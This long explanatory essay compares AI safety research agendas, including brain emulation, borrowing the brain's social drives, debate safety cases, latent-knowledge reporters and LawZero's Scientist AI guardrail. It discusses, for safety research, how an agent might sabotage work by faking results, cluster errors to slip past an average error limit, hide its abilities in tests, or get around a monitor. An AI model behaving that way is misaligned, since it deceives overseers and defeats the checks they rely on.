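Whole brain emulation would give software human values by copying a mind that already has them. Even a perfect estimate of how often an AI system will do something catastrophic wouldn't give the system good values. But most of the steps towards whole brain emulation would make nobody safer if the work stopped there. Some researchers propose emulating only particular parts of the brain, but they have little evidence so far that this would make AI safer.

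### A trusted mind in software

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the full ambition, which is to scan a particular human brain in detail and build a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. With current methods, researchers would have to use a dead brain, preserved and cut into slices tens of nanometres thick.

The safety argument is that a model of a person's brain would have that person's values without anyone having to specify them or train them in with an imperfect grader. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues add that we have experience with human-like intelligence. If developers emulated a trusted alignment researcher, they could also copy the emulation and perhaps speed it up. A hundred copies running at ten times normal speed would do a thousand researcher-years of work in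 a year. However, Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run more slowly than real brains if computing power is the bottleneck.

A convincing imitation of the researcher wouldn't be enough. Suppose a brain is in state *x*(*t*) at time *t*, receives input *I* and produces output *O*(*t*). Then

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)).

A simulation only has to match the original's outputs, whereas an emulation must also have the same *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary didn't mention, it would probably make one up. Such a model might also give all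 the writer's usual answers about honesty, then behave quite differently in a situation the writer never described.

A faithful copy could still be dangerous. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people wage war, favour their own group and are easy to manipulate, and that great intelligence doesn't guarantee ethical behaviour. Even identical twins can lead very different lives, so a copy might change as its experiences diverged from the original's. A researcher who is trustworthy in an ordinary job has also never been tested with the power to outthink everyone else using a hundred copies.

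### Where on the ladder does safety begin?

Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible achievements. The last column of the table describes what each would do for AI safety if research went no further.

| Rung | What researchers would have | Likely safety benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at one size scale, with their properties and interactions | None directly |
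| 1b. Complete scan | A detailed three-dimensional scan of a brain | None directly |
| 2. Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined | None directly, but researchers could look for the circuits behind social behaviour |
| 3. Functional emulation | A model with basic brain activity, such as that of deep sleep or waking | A place to test theories about those circuits |
| 4. Species-generic emulation | A model with the full range of typical human behaviour and ability to learn | A worker with human drives, but with no past conduct to judge it by |
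| 5. Individual emulation | A model more like one person's brain than any other, with most of that person's memories and skills | Possibly a trusted researcher |
| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | A model that can fill a particular human role, such as a job | Safety research that people can use |
| 6b. Mind emulation | A model with the same kind of conscious experience as the original | Nothing more, and its users would have to consider its welfare |
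| 6c. Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original person | Nothing more |

Sandberg and Bostrom call the scan, parts list and database "useful in themselves", meaning useful for research. They say the same of emulations of small parts of the brain, such as the retina, but leave these emulations off the ladder. A working retina model would show that the method works, but it wouldn't have any values to copy.

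An emulation could meet rung 5 by resembling Alice's brain more than anyone else's and still lack her self-restraint, just as some people lose their self-restraint after a brain injury. At rung 6a, the strictest test is whether people who know Alice can tell the emulation from her, but they have mostly seen her in ordinary situations. For animals, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a more revealing test, which is to train an animal before scanning it and check whether the emulation responds as trained. It is hard to think of an equivalent test for a person's integrity.

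The higher rungs also depend on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the existence of a level of detail below which researchers can ignore the particulars. For example, engineers can emulate a computer's logic without modelling its electric currents. If the brain has no such level, whole brain emulation is probably infeasible. Most experts at a 2007 workshop guessed that the right level lay between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. If the right level is finer than that, an expensive scan could lack the information needed for every rung that matters to safety.

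### What do partial emulations reproduce?

Zanichelli and colleagues found meaningful progress only in small animals. Models of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, reproduce some basic behaviours in a simulated body, and models of the whole fruit-fly brain have correctly predicted how neurons respond in circuits for feeding and grooming. But none of the models they rated scored highly on all ten of their measures. Most models leave out neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how whole circuits behave. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing single cells and single spikes, so researchers can't fully check a model against the living brain.

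Work on fruit flies in 2026 has produced impressive partial models but no faithful copy of a fly. In March the start-up Eon Systems announced a brain model with more than 125,000 neurons in a virtual body, which *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes as "very much a work-in-progress". After a new map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord came out in September, enthusiasts posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that most of these demonstrations don't simulate the whole path from sensation to movement, and that one game-playing fly had learned a single track and made little use of its vision. Narrower studies have done better. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, simulated the nerve cord and isolated three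 neurons that can generate a walking rhythm. In November, researchers at the Janelia campus in the United States presented a model that connects the nervous system to 96 leg muscles, according to 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*. When they prompted it to turn, some of its neurons behaved much like those of living flies. These successes may not carry over to people, because wiring determines much of what a fly's brain does, while learning plays a far larger part in the mammalian cortex, as Mineault notes.

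### Borrowing the brain's social drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, wants to find out what makes people tend to be nice to their friends and family. Developers might then put something like it into future AI systems, without emulating anyone.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the theory that the proposal relies on, which divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. On this account, the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain, includes the cortex, and learns from experience much as an artificial neural network does. The steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the goals and rewards that shape this learning.

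Suppose, for example, that a child shares a toy and a friend smiles. The steering subsystem makes the smile rewarding, so the learning subsystem comes to favour sharing and anything else that seems likely to please the friend. A developer who understood this process could write a similar reward into an AI's training. This reward would be designed to make the AI care about people, unlike the reward from a grader that favours whatever looks good.

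For this to work, the theory has to be roughly right, and researchers have to find the mechanism that produces social drives. That mechanism can't be a simple rule for sharing other people's feelings, because a friend's sadness may make us sad, but a rival's may please us, and someone who laughs while we suffer makes us angry. If developers copied these reactions without understanding what triggers each one, they might give an AI spite as well as sympathy.

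Future AI systems must also learn enough like a brain for this work to be useful. Byrnes's talk *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1* warns that its ideas may be less useful if advanced AI doesn't use model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system builds a model of the world and plans with it to obtain rewards. Even an AI with human drives might not turn out kind if its "childhood" were very different, because human kindness depends on the surrounding culture as well as on innate rewards and how the brain learns.

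The evidence so far is mainly a synthesis of existing neuroscience. Nobody has yet done the decisive experiment, which would show a capable AI trained with such rewards treating people well even when nobody is checking. Byrnes also looks for clues in a group of personality disorders, including the antisocial and narcissistic types, in which the mechanism behind kindness evidently doesn't work in the usual way. People with these disorders can be highly intelligent, which suggests that kindness depends on something separate from general ability. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to copy the mechanism, but it also means an AI could copy human intelligence without human kindness.

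Copying only part of the mechanism behind human social instincts could be worse than copying none of it, because an AI that wanted approval but didn't care about people's welfare would have a reason to flatter and deceive them. A safer partial result would be a general theory of which rewards produce which motives. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, an update to Byrnes's series of essays, makes "reward function design" a priority alongside the study of social instincts. Researchers could test such a theory on simple artificial agents, and it might help anyone who trains AI with rewards, even if the hypothalamus remained poorly understood.

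### Learning from the senses

Mineault and colleagues assess eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer, some of which would simulate an entire mind. They favour copying only selected strengths of the brain, such as reliable perception and cooperation, and leaving out its faults.

One concrete proposal is to emulate the sensory parts of a brain to help make AI harder to fool. Attackers can trick an image-recognition system with changes too small for people to notice. In one example, the system confidently classifies an altered photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave. To learn how brains avoid such mistakes, researchers would show animals thousands of images, record their neurons' responses and train a "sensory digital twin" to predict them. The twin has a core, which turns each image into a set of features, and a separate readout for each neuron, which predicts that neuron's activity from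 the features. Researchers could study the core to learn what makes perception reliable, then build the same principles into AI.

They would need enough recordings to train the twin. Mineault and colleagues fitted the results of earlier studies to the curve

*F* = σ(*a* log *t* + *c*),

where *F* is the fraction of the explainable variation in neural activity that the twin predicts, *t* is the recording time, *a* and *c* are constants, and σ is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. They estimate that reaching 80% would take about 3 hours of recording in the primary visual cortex of macaque monkeys, 8 hours in the same area in mice, and 26 hours in V4, a later stage of the macaque visual system. A session with current electrodes lasts only three or four hours, so V4 would require repeated recordings. These estimates are also for images similar to those used in training, while safety depends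 on how a system copes with unfamiliar ones.

Other researchers have used brain data directly as a training signal, by rewarding an image classifier for representing images the way neurons do. One study used recordings from about 8,000 mouse neurons and raised a classifier's accuracy on noisy images by 22.5%. But most of these studies compared their classifiers only with networks that had no other protection.

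Mineault and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, using a robust artificial network in place of the brain. They trained "student" networks on a simple classification task, then attacked them. With the smallest training set, ordinary students were right 45% of the time under attack, while students that also matched the robust network's internal activity were right 62% of the time. Adversarial training, an existing method that trains networks on attacks, reached 68%, and combining the two methods added at most about one percentage point. In a further test with small photographs, noise in the internal activity reduced and eventually eliminated the benefit of matching it. Real brain recordings are noisy, so for now they look like a poor substitute for adversarial training. Mineault and colleagues see only a narrow direct route from neural data to robust AI, but hope that understanding the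 brain's methods will inspire better algorithms.

A more ambitious proposal is to fine-tune AI systems on human brain data so that they interpret unfamiliar situations and instructions as people would. This would need much better recordings of human brain activity. Functional MRI, the usual way to record it in healthy people, averages over tens of thousands of neurons at each point, and many different models fit the data equally well. An AI could therefore match the scans without thinking as the person does. Similarly, the reporter in the diamond vault example could match every label without reporting the information the predictor had.

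Better perception is useful even if every other use of neuroscience fails. For example, a self-driving car is safer if it can recognise a child in a snowstorm. But better perception wouldn't change a scheming agent's goals, and might make the agent more capable.

### Could the parts make AI more dangerous?

Sandberg and Bostrom recognised in 2008 that understanding the brain could help people build AI before anyone emulated a human. They gave the example of simulating the cortex's circuits and learning rules efficiently enough to use them as a general learning system. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that a push for emulation might instead lead to AI built from half-understood brain mechanisms.

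This order of events is plausible because a learning rule is useful as soon as someone understands it, while an emulation also needs an accurate scan and good models of everything else. If the theory of two subsystems is right, companies also have a commercial reason to copy the learning subsystem first, since it provides most of the ability, and leave the source of human kindness for later. The fly research is a small example of a mechanism becoming available early, since Pugliese and colleagues extracted the walking circuit from a model that was far from a complete fly. Unlike a walking rhythm, an equally compact account of how the cortex learns might be harmful.

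One reply is that researchers could emulate a brain without understanding it. In theory, they could record every component and how it interacts with its neighbours without learning how the whole produces intelligence, which would leave AI companies less to borrow. Sandberg and Bostrom make this case but concede that researchers would need some functional understanding to know which data to collect and how to test their models. AI companies could still borrow that understanding, so the danger is smaller but remains.

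Byrnes defends the research differently in his talk, arguing that people should prepare for brain-like AI because it is very likely to arrive "for better or worse". This is a good reason to study the steering subsystem but a poor one to study how the cortex learns, because even if brain-like AI is inevitable, research that brings it forward leaves less time to make it safe.

The objection is also somewhat weaker now that AI has become so capable without detailed brain maps, because brain research may add little to the danger. But the same progress makes it less likely that a human emulation will arrive in time to help.

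Mineault and colleagues recommend choosing work that improves safety without greatly increasing capability. That would favour research on social drives over research on general learning, but many projects would improve both safety and capability. For example, an AI that copes better with unfamiliar situations makes fewer accidental mistakes, but can also do more harm if its goals are bad.

### Compared with component proofs

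A brain database needs years of further work before it produces even one trustworthy researcher, whereas proven file controls reduce one risk as soon as an operator installs them. Emulation therefore has a threshold curve, with direct benefits beginning around rung 4 or 5. Before then, it could do more harm than good if the research reveals how to build more powerful AI.

The narrower proposals differ in how useful partial success would be. Better sensory models could bring small, steady gains in reliability. The social-drive proposal depends more on several things all going right, because a correct theory of human kindness helps little if future AI systems learn differently.

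Full success would be a faithful emulation of a good person's whole brain. Unlike any component proof, it would provide good goals from the start and could work on the alignment problems that other agendas had left unsolved.

How suddenly that benefit would arrive depends on which technology matures last. If it is computing power, Sandberg and Bostrom expect that people will see emulations of increasingly complex animals and have time to prepare. Researchers could use those emulations to check whether learned behaviour and temperament survive copying, which would provide some evidence about whether to trust a human emulation. If a good model of how neurons work comes last, researchers might go from simple animals to humans quickly, with little time for such checks.

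## How can an agenda be arranged so that each stage is useful?

Brain emulation would bring most of its safety benefit near the end of the project. Researchers on other agendas have more freedom to arrange their work so that it helps earlier. They can start in an easier setting, accept a weaker guarantee, divide the problem into parts that have other uses, try first to beat an existing method, or use a limited version as a safeguard. Many agendas combine several of these approaches, each of which works only under certain conditions.

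### Narrow the setting, then widen it

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for the UK AI Security Institute. It concerns a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by faking results.

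Developers would train the agent to be honest through debate. One copy of the model, the prover, breaks an answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. People, or a model that imitates their judgement, decide whether the last claim is true, and training rewards the copy that did better. If the rules are right, a dishonest copy loses even on questions that the judges couldn't have answered alone.

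The agent then works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, take out something like a research paper and reset the data centre. Meanwhile they keep testing its actions by debate and retraining it on the results. The argument that this is safe depends on four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
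2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued retraining keeps the error rate below a limit, ε, while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

The setting is narrow because it includes only cases where a few mistakes do little damage. Where a single action could be disastrous, retraining comes too late and even a tiny error rate is too high, so claims 3 and 4 both fail. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope to widen the setting in two ways. Developers might use debate to test several candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. They might also expose a model that is waiting to misbehave when the stakes are high, using a method for finding situations in which a model would behave differently. The narrow case may require such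 a method anyway.

Narrowing the setting works if the methods carry over to the wider setting, or if the narrow setting is valuable in itself. The debate setting might be valuable in itself because an early advanced AI could do useful alignment research there. Narrowing fails when the method relies on what made the narrow setting easy. Before they start, researchers can check for this by listing the features of the narrow setting that their method uses and noting which ones the wider setting lacks. In the debate example, the list would include the chance to retrain after a mistake.

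### Keep the setting and weaken the guarantee

Buhl and colleagues also settle for a limit on the error rate instead of a guarantee that the agent is always honest. The graded levels of proof for guaranteed-safe AI allow a similar compromise. A limit like this is useful only if people know how many errors they can tolerate.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions before each reset and 0.1% of its actions are bad, an average of one per run. If sabotage requires five bad actions and the errors are independent, about 0.4% of runs contain at least five. If sabotage requires only one, about 63% of runs contain enough. The same guarantee can therefore be reassuring or nearly worthless, depending on how much damage a single error can do.

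A weaker guarantee fails most badly when errors cluster. In 1,000 such runs the agent makes about 1,000 errors. A scheming agent could behave perfectly in 800 runs and make five errors in each of the other 200, sabotaging 20% of the runs without exceeding the average. Buhl and colleagues guard against some of this by assuming that every error does as much harm as possible, and by resetting the data centre so that errors don't accumulate from one run to the next. Developers would also need to limit the errors in each run, since a limit on the average allows clustering.

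### Divide the problem into parts with other uses

ARIA's proof tools survived the loss of the programme's machine-learning area because people outside the programme could use them. Researchers can find such parts in advance by mapping which results depend on which.

ARC published a diagram of this kind in 2024. Its arrows lead from each problem to the problems that solving it would help solve. Better explanations of neural networks would help researchers estimate rare failures and recognise when a model produces an output for an unusual reason. Progress on those problems would in turn help keep models aligned in unfamiliar situations and elicit latent knowledge. ARC notes that some problems require solving every sub-problem, while for others solving any one is enough. Anyone who draws such a diagram should therefore mark each group of arrows "all" or "any".

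The label makes a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that a theory of explanations has a 20% chance of working and that, if it does, each of two applications has an independent 30% chance. If either application is enough, the agenda's chance of success is

0.2 × (1 − 0.7²) = 10.2%.

If it needs both, the chance is 0.2 × 0.3², or 1.8%. Adding a third alternative application raises the overall chance from 10.2% to 13.1%, but raising the theory's chance from 20% to 30% would raise the overall chance to 15.3%. All the applications depend on the theory, so adding more doesn't help if the theory fails.

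The map should also show who outside the agenda could use a result even if the rest failed. ARC lists further sub-problems, including how to measure the quality of an explanation and how to keep an estimator from choosing explanations that bias its answer. A good measure of quality might help anyone who studies neural networks, but a way to prevent the bias is useful mainly to people who already have such an estimator.

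The debate safety case can also serve as such a map, because Buhl and colleagues mark where evidence is missing. The case depends on all four of its claims, so filling one gap isn't enough to show that the agent is safe to use. But some of the missing results might be useful elsewhere.

| Gap in the argument | Result that would fill it | Possible use outside debate |
|---|---|---|
| A model may avoid trying good strategies so that training never reinforces them | Evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards | Checking whether a model hides its abilities in tests |
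| A false argument may be too complicated for either debater to refute | Rules under which such arguments lose, with a proof | Little |
| Judges may make the same mistake repeatedly | Measurements of where people misjudge and why | Any training that relies on human feedback |
| Tiny changes in the estimated probabilities may reverse the answer | Evidence of how often this happens with real research questions | Little |

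A funder who doubts that debate will work might still pay for the research on human misjudgement, but the proof about complicated arguments is worth funding only for someone who expects most of the other gaps to close.

Dividing a problem fails when none of the pieces includes the hard part. Buhl and colleagues leave open how far honest answers lead to aligned actions, and separate teams could close every gap in the table without settling this question. A map can also go out of date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases for paying too little attention to hazards throughout a system's life, which safety cases in older safety-critical industries are meant to address. By that standard, researchers should redraw the map whenever an experiment reveals a new kind of failure.

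### Beat a method people already use

The obvious users of a result that beats an existing method are the people who use that method now. Such a result also gives researchers an early sign that their theory is useful. The comparison is informative only if the existing method is what users would otherwise choose with the same data and budget.

Researchers can easily compare a new method with too weak an alternative. ARC's early methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs, for example, beat random sampling but not red-teaming, in which researchers search for inputs that cause a failure. Developers would probably try red-teaming first, so they had little reason to switch to ARC's methods.

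Test conditions can also make a new method look better than it is. In experiments that Buhl and colleagues review, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. So far, the benefit has not appeared when the judges knew as much as the debaters, or nearly as much. A company could reasonably use debate when an agent has read thousands of files that its supervisor hasn't, but these experiments don't support using it when both have the same evidence and the agent's only advantage is better reasoning.

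An agenda can be worth continuing even if its method loses to an existing one, because the existing method may fail on future models. ARC points out that in some theoretical cases, red-teaming can't find the dangerous input. Researchers can include such a case in the comparison, designed so that the existing method must fail. If the new method fails there too, its defenders have much less reason to claim that it will be useful on future models.

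### Put a limited version to work as a safeguard

Scientist AI is a plan for a system that predicts events without trying to influence them. Its best-known advocate is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* The system would first screen the actions of other AI systems and later help people do research.

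*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. The paper's proposed Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, restrict the ways to act and have no goals. One part of it would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true.

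Much of the plan depends on how developers prepare the training data. If someone writes "AI will never surpass humans", the system learns only that someone wrote it. The system treats the claim's truth as a separate unknown and estimates it from all its evidence. The aim is to avoid producing the human simulator from the diamond vault example, which reports what a person would believe.

Training must also ignore the effects of the system's own predictions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game to be right. A predictor rewarded for accuracy about events it could influence would have a similar incentive, so its developers would train it only on a fixed set of past data.

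To screen another AI system's proposed action, Scientist AI would work in three steps:

1. List the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, such as "do no serious harm".
2. Estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of them.
3. Block the action if that probability is above a threshold.

A guardrail that considers many interpretations makes it harder for an agent to exploit a loophole, but it can also block a lot of harmless work. If each of 20 interpretations wrongly ruled out 2% of harmless actions, independently of the others, the guardrail would block about a third of all harmless actions.

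Scientist AI would screen its own answers too. Suppose a user asks whether a certain recipe would produce a deadly toxin, and the system puts the chance at 55%. In LawZero's example, it then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, and withholds it. The rule compares the risk with and without the answer. If *p* is the probability of harm after releasing the answer and *p*₀ the probability after withholding it, the system withholds the answer when

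ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. If the risk without the answer were 10%, the difference in the toxin example would be about 1.35.

Small risks can accumulate. With α at 0.1, fifty answers, each just below the threshold, could together multiply the odds of harm by nearly *e*⁵, or 148. That would raise a risk of one in a million to about one in 6,700. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a separate limit on the total risk, but it leaves open how a working system should divide that limit among individual answers.

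In the later research role, the system would generate competing theories and work out which experiment would best distinguish them. People would then run the experiment. Bengio and colleagues also hope to use the system to study whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. An ordinary agent might sabotage that work by suggesting code with a hidden flaw.

### What has Scientist AI shown so far?

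Bengio and colleagues' main result is a theorem that limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They group possible predictors by how well they score in training. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most *C* × *R*.

They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. For example, a chatbot might slowly damage the mental health of 100 users over 100 critical turns of conversation each, while a guardrail wrongly approved all 10,000 turns. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

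Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors might not be independent, because a single mistake could cause all of them. A predictor that wrongly treated isolating people from their friends as harmless might approve all 10,000 turns. If one predictor in 100 made that mistake, *R* would be at least 1% in some group. The theorem is correct whatever the value of *R*, but nobody can calculate *R* or *C* directly. Experiments could show that *R* is large by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that *R* is small.

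There is much less experimental evidence. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces the theorem and proposes experiments. The theorem comes with a specification of what preparing the training data must achieve, but no algorithm for doing it. None of the three papers on LawZero's *Research* page tests the guardrail. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components at scale. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero's immediate goal was a guardrail for existing models and that it hadn't settled on a final product.

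### Does the early guardrail need the hard part first?

A limited version is a useful safeguard if it can do some good while it is still unreliable. If it has to be trustworthy from the start, researchers still have to solve the full problem first.

Bengio and colleagues planned in 2025 to build the first guardrail by fine-tuning an existing language model to explain possible harms and estimate their probability. They would later train the full version from scratch with the new method. This lets them build a guardrail early, but it lacks the main reason to trust the full version. It starts from a model that learned by imitating people, which they consider a source of hidden goals, and the 2026 theorem doesn't cover it.

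They also require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI system it guards, so that the system can't easily get around it. To screen the most capable agents, LawZero would therefore need an equally capable model that it could trust, which is close to the full ambition. Even the full version would only partly solve the latent knowledge problem, because the predictor might have internal beliefs it can't put into words.

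The requirements for the early guardrail are much weaker when it screens weaker agents for harms that people can recognise afterwards. A company could test it on past accidents, such as deleted databases or payments to the wrong account, and compare it with the company's existing monitor. If the guardrail caught accidents the monitor missed, it would be useful even if neither could stop a capable schemer. The design fails if the company then gives a more capable agent wider permissions because the guardrail did well on accidents.

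### A four-stage plan for latent knowledge

Suppose a small team wants a method that makes any model report what it knows. The team starts with software agents' reports on their own work, such as "all the tests pass", because people can check these by running the code. Each stage has a stopping criterion, a result chosen in advance that would lead the team to drop that line of work. The numbers in this example are invented.

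| | 1. Test set | 2. Detector | 3. Wider use | 4. Full reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Result** | 5,000 agent reports that people have checked and labelled true or false | A tool that reads a model's activations and flags false reports about software | The detector's error rates on four other kinds of work, such as legal research | A reporter that is honest even where nobody can check, with an argument for why |
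| **User** | Anyone who builds monitors | Staff who review agents' code | Auditors deciding where to use the detector | Developers whose models know things that no person does |
| **Known limit** | Includes only falsehoods that people could find | Covers one model and one kind of work, and a report it doesn't flag may still be false | Covers only work that experts can check, even if slowly | The argument may rest on an assumption that nobody can test |
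| **Stopping criterion** | An ordinary monitor that reads the agent's text already catches 95% of false reports | The detector catches under 25% of the false reports that the ordinary monitor misses | It falls below 25% on three of the four kinds of work | After two redesigns, a red team can still pass every test with a reporter that imitates human beliefs |
| **What remains if work ends there** | A benchmark for other monitors | The benchmark, and a working detector if it passed | A list of where the detector works and where it doesn't | The earlier tools and a counterexample for other researchers |

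The team sets the 25% criterion by asking the staff who would use the detector, beforehand, how much checking they would accept. The staff say that at least one in six of the reports they read should be false. Suppose that agents file 10,000 reports a week, of which 200 are false, and the ordinary monitor catches 120 of those. The detector wrongly flags 1% of the 9,800 true reports, or 98. If it also catches 20 of the 80 false reports that the monitor missed, or 25%, the staff must read 118 reports to find 20 false ones, about one in six. If it catches only eight, about one in 13 of the reports they read is false.

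The largest gap in the plan comes before the last stage. Everything up to that point uses answers that people can check, and on those a human simulator does as well as an honest reporter. The team therefore builds a practice version of the hard problem by training a small model on documents hidden from the people who label the reporter's training data. A reporter will get questions about these documents right only if it reports what the model has learned instead of imitating the labellers. The researchers have read the documents, so they can tell which kind of reporter they have. The practice version still can't show how a reporter would answer questions about facts that no person knows.

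The practice version doesn't depend on the detector, so part of the team can begin it in the first year. The team can also use it to find out early, with little effort, whether the reporter is likely to fail.

Someone has to retrain and retest the detector each time the company changes models, because a new model will have different activations. Unless the team arranges before the grant ends for the company to take over this work, the detector may be useful for only a few months.

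## What does designing for partial success cost?

A team that builds a detector as a step toward an honest reporter has less time to work on the reporter. The loss depends on how much that time would have improved the reporter. The prospect of early results can also change which problems people attempt, and some researchers believe this has already drawn the field away from alignment.

### When does standalone work take effort from the goal?

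Suppose the full goal is worth 100 and a team has a 10% chance of reaching it if it works on nothing else, so the expected value is 10. Standalone results would be worth 8 if they took all the effort. If both values are proportional to effort and the team gives a share *s* to standalone work, the total is

10(1 − *s*) + 8*s* = 10 − 2*s*.

Every hour that the team moves to standalone work therefore loses value.

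Now suppose that the full goal needs only 70% of the effort and that more wouldn't improve its chances, perhaps because success depends on one theorist's ideas. The remaining 30% can produce standalone results worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 without reducing those chances, and the total rises to 12.4.

To tell which case it is in, a team has to know how much a small loss of effort would reduce its chance of full success. It can estimate this from what held up its work in recent months. The team may have effort to spare if people were waiting for computing time or for someone to have an idea, but it probably doesn't if they had promising experiments and no time to run them. This evidence is weak, because someone who looks idle may be about to have the idea, and people who would enjoy the standalone work are motivated to believe that the main goal doesn't need them.

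The team also needs to know how quickly standalone value builds up with effort. If the team already needs a test set for its own research, publishing it may take little more than writing instructions. If 5% of the effort yields half of the standalone value, the total is 0.95 × 10 + 4, or 13.5, even after taking that time from the full goal. But users of a published tool want repairs and new versions. If supporting them grew to 40% of the team's effort without adding any value, the total would fall back to 10.

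The 10% is a guess. If the real chance is below 8%, standalone work is the better use of all the effort, but nobody can distinguish 7% from 10% for an untested research agenda. When the real chance is near 8%, a wrong choice loses little expected value. At a real chance of 30%, though, a team that did only standalone work would lose 22 points of expected value, so hedging gives up the most value on the agendas most likely to succeed.

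### Which part should come first?

A team that wants early results tends to start with the easy parts. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt used to do this. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* describes how, after finishing the easy parts, Steinhardt would often hit an obstacle in the hard part that ruined the whole plan and wasted most of the earlier work. Steinhardt now starts with whatever gives the most information per unit of time. When every part of a project has to succeed, this means starting with the part that has the highest chance of failure per month of work.

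For example, suppose task A takes one month and succeeds 90% of the time, while task B takes four months and succeeds 20% of the time. The project needs both, and the team learns whether a task has failed only at the end of it. If it stops at the first failure, the expected time is

- 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 months if it starts with B
- 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 months if it starts with A.

The chance of completing the project is 18% in either order, but starting with B frees the team sooner on average. B has an 80% chance of failure and takes four months, which works out to 20 percentage points per month of work, compared with 10 for A. If B took ten months, its figure would drop to 8 and the team should start with A.

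Steinhardt also considers tasks that can fail at any moment. If a task takes time *T* and succeeds with probability *p*, its failure rate is −ln(*p*)/*T*, which is about 0.40 a month for B and 0.11 for A. The two methods can give different orders. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. The easy task should come first if failures appear only at the end, but the hard one should come first if they can appear at any moment, because its failure rate is slightly higher. Steinhardt expects both assumptions to be somewhat wrong in practice and uses only rough estimates of success.

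If A is useful by itself, starting with A becomes faster on average, because the team would do A even if B had failed. Starting with B would then always take five months, while starting with A would still take 4.6 on average, since B is pointless if A fails.

A possible deadline is another reason to start with A. Suppose the complete project is worth 100, A alone is worth 10, and there is a 50% chance that the funding ends after three months. If it doesn't, the team has time for both tasks.

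| | Value if funding ends | Value if funding continues | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 9 | 25.2 | 17.1 |
| B first | 0 | 25.2 | 12.6 |

If A were worth nothing alone, both orders would have an expected value of 9, and the team would have no reason to delay B.

A team can often avoid the choice by testing B before committing to it, which Steinhardt calls de-risking. For example, before preparing a huge dataset, a researcher can download a few thousand examples and check whether they are suitable. Suppose a two-week pilot would expose half of the cases in which B fails. The team could run the pilot, complete A, and attempt B only if the pilot went well. It would have A after six weeks, and the whole project's expected time would fall from 4.6 months to about 3.7.

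Steinhardt also recommends replacing a difficult component with a version that cheats, to see how well the rest of the system could work. In the diamond vault, researchers could give the guards the true answers an honest reporter would give. If the guards still lost the diamond because they reacted too slowly, even a perfect reporter wouldn't have saved it. The researchers would learn this without solving the latent-knowledge problem, but they still wouldn't know whether they could build the reporter.

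### The monkey and the pedestal

*Tackle the Monkey First* (Teller, 2016) gives the simpler advice to start with the hardest part of a project. Astro Teller, who runs Alphabet's moonshot company X, imagines a team that has to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. The team should spend no time on the pedestal, but some people will build it first. Their manager will soon ask for an update, and they would rather show a finished pedestal than list reasons why monkeys can't talk. Annie Duke, who writes about decision-making, adds that work on the pedestal makes the project harder to abandon, because people don't want to feel that they wasted that work.

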